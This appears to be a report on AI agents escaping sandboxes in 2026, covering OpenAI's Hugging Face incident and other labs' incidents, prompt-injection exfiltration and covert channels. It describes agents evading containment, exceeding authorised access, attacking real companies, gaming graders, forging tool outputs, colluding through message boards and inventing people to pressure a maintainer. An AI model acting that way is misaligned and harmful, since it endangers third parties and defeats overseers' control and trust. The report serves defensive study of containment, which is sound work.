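A second test of Firecracker soon qualified that result. Vercel, a cloud company that runs each customer's code in a Firecracker microVM, invited hackers to break out. According to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, the challenge had a prize fund of $1 million and also covered the firewall that limits where sandboxed code can connect. Vercel paid only for demonstrated breaks, not theoretical flaws.

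One entrant, Paulos Yibelo, used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reasoning in finding a flaw. The flaw let code inside a sandbox read parts of the host's memory on Vercel's live system, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). Yibelo also crashed a host and took full control of one, but only on his own test machines. Vercel said that no entrant had shown they could read a customer's files or secrets.

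The flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, which handles traffic from every sandbox, not in Firecracker itself. According to The Stack, the only remaining ways out of a microVM are the program that manages the virtual machine, the hypervisor's interface, and the emulated storage and network devices. This flaw suggests that the list should also include the host code that processes what the devices pass on. Yibelo directed the work and checked the model's findings, so this case is weaker evidence than the Trail of Bits test about what an agent would do alone.

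In November, researchers disclosed a similar flaw. According to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026), the researchers used it to read 127 GB of a host's memory from inside a virtual machine at the cloud company DigitalOcean. The flaw affected hosts that had AMD processors and let customers run further virtual machines inside their own.

Agents can also communicate without leaving their virtual machines. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI told agents in separate microVMs to exchange secrets without using the network or a shared writable file. The agents did this by varying and measuring the speed of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that both machines used. Lampson described this kind of covert channel in 1973. Agents on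 physically separate machines don't share a cache, which is one reason to pay for separate hardware when agents must not coordinate. The tests also found escapes from virtual machines, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

### A small chance, many times

Even a sandbox that almost always holds may not hold for long against an agent that keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

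1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 0.1%. After 100 attempts the chance is about 10%, after 693 it is 50%, and after 1,000 it is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

At $1 each, those 1,000 attempts would cost $1,000. A company that runs a million agent sessions a year would have to make p far smaller or make sure that very few sessions include an attempt.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the actual success rate can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. In Anthropic's figures for prompt injection, a different kind of attack, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a 9.5% success rate after 100 attempts, but the measured rate was only 5–6%, even though the attackers were adapting, which should have raised it. Rounding may explain part of the gap. Some cases may also have been much harder than others, so that repeated attempts at those achieved little.

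Sandboxes differ in the same way. Suppose one in every thousand has a flaw the agent can use, and the others have none. The average chance of escape is still 0.1%, but making 1,000 attempts on a single sandbox doesn't raise it, because no number of attempts will work on a sandbox without a flaw. However, companies run thousands of copies of the same sandbox, and an attack that works on one copy will probably work on all the others.

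Monitoring changes the calculation more than a slightly stronger wall would. Say that each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting someone who then stops the agent for good. However long the agent keeps trying, its chance of ever getting out is:

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If p is 0.1%, that comes to about 9% when d is 1% and about 1% when d is 10%. The crashes on SandboxEscapeBench suggest that d could be fairly high for the hardest escapes, if someone treats a crashed sandbox as a possible attack. But an agent that can study a copy of the software elsewhere can make its failed attempts there, where no one is watching.

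### Why extra layers may add little

The usual response to an imperfect wall is to build a second one. The chance that an agent gets through layers A and B is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A has failed)

If two layers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If instead half of each layer's failures come from a flaw in code they share, that flaw defeats both layers 0.5% of the time, or 50 times as often. Adding a third layer built on the same code would leave the risk at about 0.5%.

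Two layers can fail together even if they share no code and have nothing else in common, because an agent skilled enough to break the first is more likely than average to be able to break the second. This raises the second figure in the product, the chance that the second layer fails once the first has.

According to Anthropic, Claude Cowork's local virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms, but the virtual machine's own kernel enforces four of them. An agent that takes over that kernel gets past all four at once, leaving only two.

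In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI tested Claude Cowork, which runs its agent in a virtual machine on the user's Mac. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* reports that a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel gave the agent full control inside it, and that a writable connection to the Mac's file system then exposed files on the host, including cloud credentials. Anthropic had said the design showed the agent only the folder the user selected and Claude's own settings folder, but the two remaining mechanisms evidently didn't enforce that limit.

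Techzine reports that a fix for the kernel flaw had been available since mid-June. Anthropic classified the vulnerability report as "informative" and did not release a specific patch, although the latest version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default.

Layers are more likely to fail independently if they use different code and hardware, and if different people configure them. When a container runs inside a virtual machine on a Linux host, the two layers are usually not fully independent, because both depend on Linux kernels that share most of their code.

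### The parts that held

Anthropic's experience with standard isolation software is more encouraging. The company reports that gVisor, the hypervisor and the Linux kernel's system-call filter have all been dependable across its products, while the parts it built itself have failed. In one case, its proxy for controlling outgoing traffic let data out to an approved address. In three others, Claude Code ran instructions from a downloaded project before asking the user whether to trust the project.

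Anthropic says this is because skilled attackers have been testing the standard parts since long before AI agents existed, while its own code was new. Other incidents fit this pattern. In the Accomplish AI test, the hypervisor held, and the weak point outside the virtual machine was how Anthropic had connected it to the Mac. The OpenAI agents that reached the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 got out through a package proxy they were allowed to use, The Stack reports, not through a flaw in the sandbox's design.

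That record covers only the attacks that agents and outsiders have so far made on Anthropic's products. Trail of Bits and Yibelo both defeated standard software by running a capable model against it for a long time. Most of today's agents have no reason to do that, so they are probably still more likely to get out through an operator's own proxies and shared folders than through flaws in standard software. The age of the software offers less protection than it used to against an agent that is trying to get out, because the agent can search for flaws that human attackers missed.

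### Finding the flaws first

The same skill can help defenders. Trail of Bits reported the previously unknown flaws to the developers, and a fix for Yibelo's flaw is now in the Linux kernel. While testing its own sandboxes, OpenAI found a critical flaw in a widely used compression library, which the library's developers have since patched. If the software is small and changes slowly, repeatedly finding and fixing flaws could remove most of the usable ones.

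Patching has limits, though. In the second Trail of Bits round, the model got out because the host didn't have fixes that already existed. The fix for Yibelo's flaw is deliberately partial. Its author describes it as one more layer of defence and says a fuller check is still needed. Software as large as Linux also gains new flaws with every release.

A machine-checked proof removes whole classes of flaw at once. Amazon now has one for part of the system that separates customers' virtual machines in its cloud. This component is deliberately small, and every access to a customer's memory has to pass through it. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* announced that the component runs on all of Amazon's Graviton5-based virtual machines. Chong, Dockins and colleagues describe about 330,000 lines of models and proofs, which establish that one virtual machine can't read or change another's private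 data through the operations the proofs cover.

Those operations include creating, running and shutting down a virtual machine. The proofs don't yet cover managing attached devices or some of the interrupt handling, and several of the 2026 flaws were in device and networking code. The proofs also assume that the compiler and hardware are correct. They probably don't cover leaks through the timing of a processor's cache.

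AI is already making such proofs much less work, as Dalrymple and colleagues expected. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, in 102 days. The work exposed 11 bugs in a kernel of just 6,657 lines. One of the theorems is that an unverified program run in xv6's sandbox can't modify any files except those it already had open when it started.

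The proof is 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 lines for each line of the kernel. Nobody has to read it, because a conventional program checks it, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich still had to design the overall approach and wrote prompts about three times as long as their paper. They also haven't proved that one program can't leak data to another. Linux is thousands of times larger than xv6 and changes every day, so the realistic option is to verify small components and use them where isolation depends on them. Heiser took this approach with seL4, the verified kernel that Ammann cites. Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that a small kernel reduces the attack surface without eliminating it, and that attackers have found critical flaws in unverified commercial ones.

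A proof also leaves some things to trust. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves that an agent's actions stay within a policy whatever the model outputs. The Command Gate theorem is similar, but here a computer checks the proof. The paper lists what people must still trust, including the policy, the proof checker, the compiler, and the assumption that every real effect passes through the interface the proof describes. Yibelo's flaw broke an assumption like the last one, because data from the host's memory leaked through a route nobody had meant to provide.

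Another option is to accept that the agent may take over its virtual machine and to enforce the rules outside it. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in a second, and the processor isolates them from each other and from the host. All of the agent's files and network traffic go through the supervisor, which also holds the credentials and keeps the logs. An agent that controls its own kernel still can't change the rules or delete the logs.

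In a prototype, small network messages and file operations slowed by less than 15%, but the agent's network throughput fell by 51–70%. Abdollahi and colleagues expect this to matter little for typical agent tasks. They took these measurements on a development board that only approximates the intended hardware, and their guarantees depend on the intended hardware and its firmware having no flaws. They exclude physical attacks and don't claim to close every covert channel.

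## What failed when agents left their test environments in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this without being told to, while trying to score well on a hacking test. OpenAI described the events in a technical report on 26 August, and its summary from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Several other organisations disclosed incidents that summer, but in most of those the agents already had internet access.

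### The package service

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, with tools such as a shell and Python. For many tasks the container had no internet access, and OpenAI intended most agents to work without contact with one another. But agents often need to install software packages, which usually come from public sites, so OpenAI let the containers reach an internal copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores packages and fetches new ones from the internet on request.

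This made Artifactory part of the agents' containment. Anderson's panel would have wanted such a component to be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse completely, but Artifactory is a general-purpose commercial product. Like Hardy's compiler, it had access that its users lacked, in this case to the internet, and it acted on their requests. Worse, many of the containers used the same login for it.

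### Two months of warnings

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. The next day, other agents came across notes like this and started leaving their own. The separation between agents failed in Artifactory, where almost nothing enforced it. The shared login let agents write files as well as fetch packages, so they didn't need a software flaw to leave notes.

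The barrier to the internet failed two weeks later. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to make it contact outside sites for them, partly using information from the notes. Around that time, a team inside OpenAI noticed an agent using this improvised message board, along with some forbidden internet access. The people who led the response to later events didn't know about the message board or didn't realise what it meant.

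On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory while taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

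It continued for another week, until the volume of agent activity crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. This time the responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in and took the service offline. They removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights, and reported it to JFrog. Rebuilding Artifactory wiped the message board as a side effect. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

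### The break-in at Hugging Face

A different boundary failed at almost every stage of what followed.

| Date | Boundary that failed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | The rebuilt package service | Agents reached the internet and set up a new message board |
| 9 July | The container around each agent | Two agents gained full control of the virtual machines their containers ran in |
| 10 July | Secrecy of Hugging Face logins, which users had exposed online | An agent found 14 working logins and shared them |
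| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's handling of uploaded datasets, then its internal access controls | Agents ran commands on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories |
| 19 July | Isolation inside OpenAI's own research cluster | Agents gained administrator control of the cluster and reached stored credentials |

One layer of containment, OpenAI's outbound network controls, worked for a while on 9 July. After the second agent took over its virtual machine, the controls blocked its attempt to connect directly to the internet. The agent then got out through Artifactory, which the controls had to let through.

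Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face server, they gained administrative access to several of the company's clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

An alert from OpenAI's monitoring about odd activity in the company's own systems led to the discovery on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had regained internet access. Investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

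### Why the agents kept going

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Some of the 198 are probably impossible, because not every flaw in a program can be turned into an attack, but the agents rarely gave up. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed them, the more likely they were to join the message board. This partly overlaps with the first finding, since agents also reason for longer on hard tasks.

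Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, played a smaller part. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for its public products: the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, the standing instructions to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews risky actions.

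OpenAI later found in preliminary experiments that its production instructions and surrounding software could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. These safeguards make harmful attempts rarer but don't limit what an agent can do. About 700 agents took part in the attack, so a hundredfold reduction, if it applied evenly, would still leave about seven. In July, a single agent found the Hugging Face logins that the others then used.

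The figure of 700 comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

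METR's explanation of the motive differs from the one in OpenAI's technical report, which describes agents looking for solutions to copy. According to METR, the agents worked out within hours of setting up the board how to produce the answer to any task, but they believed the automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's summary also describes this reasoning, and both accounts agree that the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

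If METR is right, storing the answer keys somewhere safer would have helped little, because an agent looking for clues about its grader can find reasons to search almost anywhere.

### Would a better wrapper have prevented it?

A better wrapper would have almost entirely removed the first cause, the shared package service. OpenAI could have given each run its own offline, read-only copy of the packages. Agents would then have had nowhere to leave notes and no service to send requests through. But they couldn't have finished tasks that needed a package missing from the copy, and OpenAI had kept the service reachable because some workloads needed it.

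Unknown software flaws are harder to guard against. OpenAI fixed one in early July and the agents used another within days, much as Trail of Bits' model found a new way out after each round of updates. No wrapper can exclude flaws that nobody has found, but it can expose less software and make sure that one flaw isn't enough to escape. The refused connection on 9 July suggests that this approach would have worked better if every route out had passed through the outbound controls. The agents also used at least one known flaw. On 19 July, they took over a machine at OpenAI using a Linux flaw that was already public.

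Better software would also have helped with some, but not all, of the warnings. If a run is supposed to have no internet access, a fixed rule can end it the first time it gets online, without anyone on call having to judge whether the access matters. Such a rule could have stopped the runs on 26 May, 43 days before the agents got back online in July. It would have had to cover Artifactory's outgoing traffic as well as the containers', because the forbidden requests came from Artifactory.

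The alert of 27 June was more ambiguous. The agents were taking a hacking test, so a rule that stopped every run at the first sign of probing might have stopped many that were going as planned. Someone had to work out what the probing was for. The responders evidently understood much of its purpose and still let the run continue.

The last cause was how OpenAI trained the model. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden library, copied the code and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no option to set one. The agent gained full control of the machine to change the time, and also received a reward. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of probing had become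 more common as training went on.

The model was in training while agents were using Artifactory to get online and exchange notes. If the sandbox had held, those attempts would have failed and training would have had less of that behavior to reinforce. A wrapper can't change what a model has already learned.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports this explanation. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Another language model simulated the result of every tool call, so no real sandbox was involved. The mix of environments was also far worse than Anthropic would knowingly use. When Anthropic reviewed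 its normal mix in April, it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems including rewarded cheating and broken tasks.

### Incidents at other organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. Irregular, an outside evaluation company, provided the test environment. The two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the machines had live internet access although the prompt told Claude they had none.

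Claude assumed, at least at first, that the real systems it reached were part of the exercise. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was unrelated to the test.

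The failure occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Even a failure this rare happens when a company runs enough tests. Checking the network settings before each evaluation would probably have prevented all six, because Claude used an open connection and didn't try to break out. Anthropic later admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

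Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 had got into another organisation's systems during a test. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by Willison (2026) in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular told Reuters that this was the same issue Anthropic had already disclosed and that there had been no sandbox escape, as Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing* reports. In a letter two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) put more of the responsibility on Meta and questioned its sandboxing, its monitoring and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

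It is less clear what failed in the case of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Frontier Security, an American start-up, said that the model had bypassed a sandbox during a test and reached the public internet. Moonshot didn't immediately respond to Reuters, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the model's behaviour or the test's configuration was at fault. Unlike OpenAI's research model, Kimi K3 is publicly available, so anyone can run it in a badly configured sandbox.

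The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in late July. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

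Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The numbers are too small to rank the models with much confidence. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, a situation similar to ExploitGym's unsolved tasks. Other agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed.

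AISI's agents also left one another public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what earlier ones had left. OpenAI's agents had needed a shared internal service to communicate this way, but agents with open internet access can use almost any website that accepts posts.

| Tests run by or for | How the agents got online | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unknown flaws in a package service | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face |
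| Anthropic | Connection left open by mistake | 6 of 141,006 runs |
| Meta | The same mistake at the same testing company | One organisation's systems |
| Frontier Security, testing Kimi K3 | In dispute | Reached GitHub |
| AISI | Access given on purpose | 10 of 122 runs |

In another OpenAI case, a research model in training entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it said it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

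### An ordinary security failure, or a warning about capability?

Many of these failures would be familiar to anyone who investigates security breaches. OpenAI's containers shared a login, one service had more access than its users, a machine lacked a security update, and staff let a suspicious run continue. Hugging Face users had exposed their passwords online. In the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, ordinary security failures explain nearly everything about how the agents got out, because the connection was open. Anthropic wrote in July that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the model's own tendency to act as its developers intend.

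OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" about what highly capable agents can now do. The agents found several unknown flaws in a weak point, were back online about a day after the tests resumed on a rebuilt service, and divided up the work even though they were on separate tasks. Poor security explains why the weak point existed, but not how the agents did these things. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. AISI likewise judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

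The capability reading therefore explains the OpenAI case better, though it depends on the security reading. Capable agents made ordinary mistakes much more harmful. More than a thousand agents met through a shared package service that would hardly have mattered with agents from a few years earlier.

Neither reading explains why the agents used their abilities in this way. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some refused to take part. But of the 533 agents METR examined that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. By the end of August, Anthropic had also revised its view of its own incidents. It still saw a failure of operational security, but it added two failures of alignment. The models had explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow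 task.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It also moved all workloads in the affected environment into microVMs, at first denied them any outbound traffic, and later removed Artifactory from the environment. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model.

OpenAI announced a wider pause on 18 August, saying it had halted some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The July incident was one reason. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026) reports that the other was the abilities of Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. Smaller training runs had resumed by late August, but the largest planned run was still on hold.

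OpenAI now designs its systems on the assumption that an agent may take over any single workload, service or machine. High-risk code must run in virtual machines behind two separate network barriers, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a compromised service from opening new routes out. These changes address the weakness of 9 July, when Artifactory provided a way around a barrier that otherwise held.

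High-risk workloads may still use a cached web service when a task needs it, and OpenAI now allows other workloads to fetch live pages only case by case. A cache that only returns stored pages is far safer than Artifactory was, but one that fetches new pages on request could give agents another way out. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload used OpenAI's existing web cache to build a relay on Hugging Face's site.

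Many of the other changes concern monitoring. Before the incident, OpenAI had automated monitors that read the reasoning its models write as they work, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. It now requires them for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The combined hour is short compared with the 13 hours the agents took to spread through Hugging Face's clusters. OpenAI is also building tools to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

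OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the monitors, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch a different kind of attack.

The monitors also need records that the agents can't alter. METR found false tool outputs in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. Agents had produced them by breaking out of their containers and replacing part of the software that ran their commands. All the examples METR saw were small tests aimed at fooling the automated scorer. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but this statement appears in a passage about training, so the two findings may concern different runs.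 A supervisor outside the agent's virtual machine, as in Airlock, would make such forgery much harder.

OpenAI is also changing its training. It is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping, and building exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task can be solved before giving it to a model. That check will be difficult for tests like ExploitGym, whose developers hadn't meant to include impossible tasks and couldn't always identify them.

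## How does harm pass through actions the gate allows?

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, the security firm PromptArmor showed in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that an attacker could use Cowork to steal a user's files. The agent stayed inside its virtual machine. Cowork's network rules allowed traffic only to addresses on a list, and the files left through a listed address that belonged to Anthropic.

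### An approved address and a stranger's account

According to Anthropic, the attack began with a malicious file in the folder the user had shared with Cowork. Hidden instructions in it led Claude to upload other files from the folder to Anthropic's file storage, into an account that belonged to the attacker. The gate on outgoing traffic applied one test:

allow(request) ⇔ destination(request) ∈ allowlist

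The gate allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist. Cowork can't function without calling Anthropic's servers, so the destination had to be on the list. The gate applied its rule correctly, and the Command Gate theorem's guarantee held.

The rule's authors had been thinking about where traffic could go. But the same address both runs the model and stores files, and it does so for every Anthropic customer. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a grant of capability, because it gives the agent every function it can reach at that address:

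granted = all functions at address 1 ∪ all functions at address 2 ∪ …

If ten approved addresses offer 50 functions each, the list grants 500 functions, although its author wrote only ten lines.

Anthropic's repair was a proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects traffic to Anthropic's servers and passes only requests carrying the token issued to that session. An upload to someone else's account needs a different key, so the proxy rejects it. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork requests from other customers' requests. But an agent that took over the virtual machine's kernel might be able to bypass a proxy located there. The repair covers only one address, so someone has to examine the functions of every other allowed address separately.

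Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that the flaw first came to light in Claude Code in October 2025, and that PromptArmor said Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Anthropic had advised users not to give the agent access to sensitive local files, but following that advice would rule out much of the work people want an office assistant to do.

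An approved server can also pass data on to a forbidden one. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security start-up AIR in which data from a Vercel sandbox reached a forbidden server this way. The sandbox never contacted the forbidden server, so its network filter had nothing to block. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw, and said Vercel needed time to work out a fix.

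An agent that takes over an approved server gains whatever access that server has, as happened with the shared package service at OpenAI. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) therefore recommends treating any internal service that an untrusted program can contact as if it were exposed to the open internet.

### When the user makes the harmful request

In the Cowork case, the harmful instruction came from a file, so a check on who gave the instruction might have caught it. That check would have failed in Anthropic's February exercise, in which an employee pasted in a colleague's prompt and Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 tries. The prompt hid the theft among routine setup steps. All 25 tries used the same prompt, so the result shows how reliably that prompt worked once pasted, not how often employees would be tricked into pasting it.

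Many defences compare the agent's next action with the user's request. If the user asks for a summary but planted text instructs the agent to share the inbox, a good check can detect the mismatch. Here the user's own request included the step that sent the credentials, so there was no mismatch to detect. A system like SARA, which turns the request into a list of permitted effects, might well have included the theft in that list.

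Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. A careful contractor might have asked why a setup script needed to send passwords to a stranger, but a check that depends on the model asking that question isn't deterministic.

Two limits would have stopped the theft, one on outgoing traffic and one on which files the agent can read. Claude Code's standard sandbox applies only the traffic limit by default, so that limit provides most of the protection, and it weakens with every address the user approves.

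This kind of theft is also hard to detect afterwards. Anthropic notes that when a planted instruction leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

### Files that other programs act on

Coding agents usually have permission to write anywhere in the project they are working on and nowhere else. But some project files contain instructions for programs that run outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions. If the agent changes such a file, a trusted program may later carry out the agent's instructions, even though the agent stayed in its sandbox and wrote only where it was allowed to.

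In July 2026, researchers at Pillar Security reported seven boundary failures in four coding tools, most of them of this kind. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) conclude in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that an agent's blast radius includes everything it can write that the host computer later trusts. The compiler in Hardy's story had the same problem, since it used its own authority to act on a file name that a user supplied.

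| Product | Findings | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 4, one of them shared with Codex and Gemini CLI | Fixed |
| OpenAI's Codex | 2, including the shared one | Fixed, with a bounty for one |
| Google's Gemini CLI | The shared one | Fixed |
| Google's Antigravity | 2 | Lowered the severity rating and did not patch |

Google called the Antigravity flaws difficult to exploit, because a user would have to be tricked or trust a project containing planted instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* argues that trusting other people's projects is an everyday risk with these tools. Developers routinely download unfamiliar code, so Google's condition rules out fewer people than it seems to. However, these are researchers' demonstrations, and Pillar sells software that monitors such handovers.

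Some of the seven happened because the software correctly applied a rule that was too loose, not because a trusted program acted on a file. One Antigravity sandbox allowed everything except a list of forbidden operations, and the list was incomplete, which is the mistake Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. Codex had a list of commands it treated as safe to run without asking. It recognised them by name, although a command's options can greatly change its effects.

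Cohen and colleagues recommend running the outside programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible, and requiring explicit approval when an agent changes a file that can start other software. The restrictions would stop some of those programs from working. Approvals would often interrupt developers, because they use coding agents to set up builds and tests, among other things.

### How much information a permitted choice carries

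Blocking file uploads and unknown addresses still leaves an agent with choices, and any choice that someone outside can observe may carry information. Suppose an agent can take one of N permitted actions. If the agent and an observer share a code that gives each action a meaning, one choice can convey at most:

log₂ N bits

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A choice between two options carries one bit, a choice among four carries two, and a choice among 33 tools carries about five. Independent choices add up, so k choices of the same size carry k times as much as one.

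The shop's refund gate allows any amount up to $100. That is 10,000 possible amounts in cents, so each refund can carry log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, enough for any four-digit number. An agent could therefore send a 16-digit card number in four refunds, each within the limit. If the gate instead required every refund to equal the price in the shop's records, each order would have only one permitted amount, and that amount would carry no information (log₂ 1 = 0).

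Even then, the agent would choose whether and when to issue the refund. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, lists the timing of calls and the decision to make a call among the channels it can't completely eliminate. To reduce how much information those channels can carry, the system sends requests in fixed time windows, pads outputs to a standard size and, for the most sensitive data, restricts answers to fixed templates. Each measure makes the agent slower or less expressive.

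OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an agent can leak private data by opening a link, because the website receives the whole address, which can contain that data. A list of trusted sites doesn't solve this, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. An earlier safeguard let ChatGPT open only addresses it had been given, without changing them, but its choice of which ones to open could still leak data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. OpenAI fixed that flaw in December 2025.

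ChatGPT now opens an address automatically only if it already appears in an independent web index that has no access to users' conversations. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI claims only that this prevents quiet leaks through the address itself. The check also triggers warnings for legitimate pages missing from the index, and OpenAI notes that frequent warnings can lead people to click through without thinking.

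The formula gives a maximum, and a real channel usually carries less. The receiver has to know the code, and the task may determine most of the agent's choices. An agent that picks strange refund amounts may also attract attention. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) notes that a hidden channel can become harder to detect only by carrying less information. This tradeoff helps protect a large database much more than a password, which is short enough to leak slowly.

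Current agents can use such channels without anyone giving them a code. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents learned to convey a secret through truthful, permitted messages. Their accuracy was 98.8%, against 25% for guessing, even though they were instructed not to disclose the secret and a monitor checked every message. Some other models did no better than guessing, so the skill may be recent. The agents were scored on whether the secret got across, and agents without that incentive may not try.

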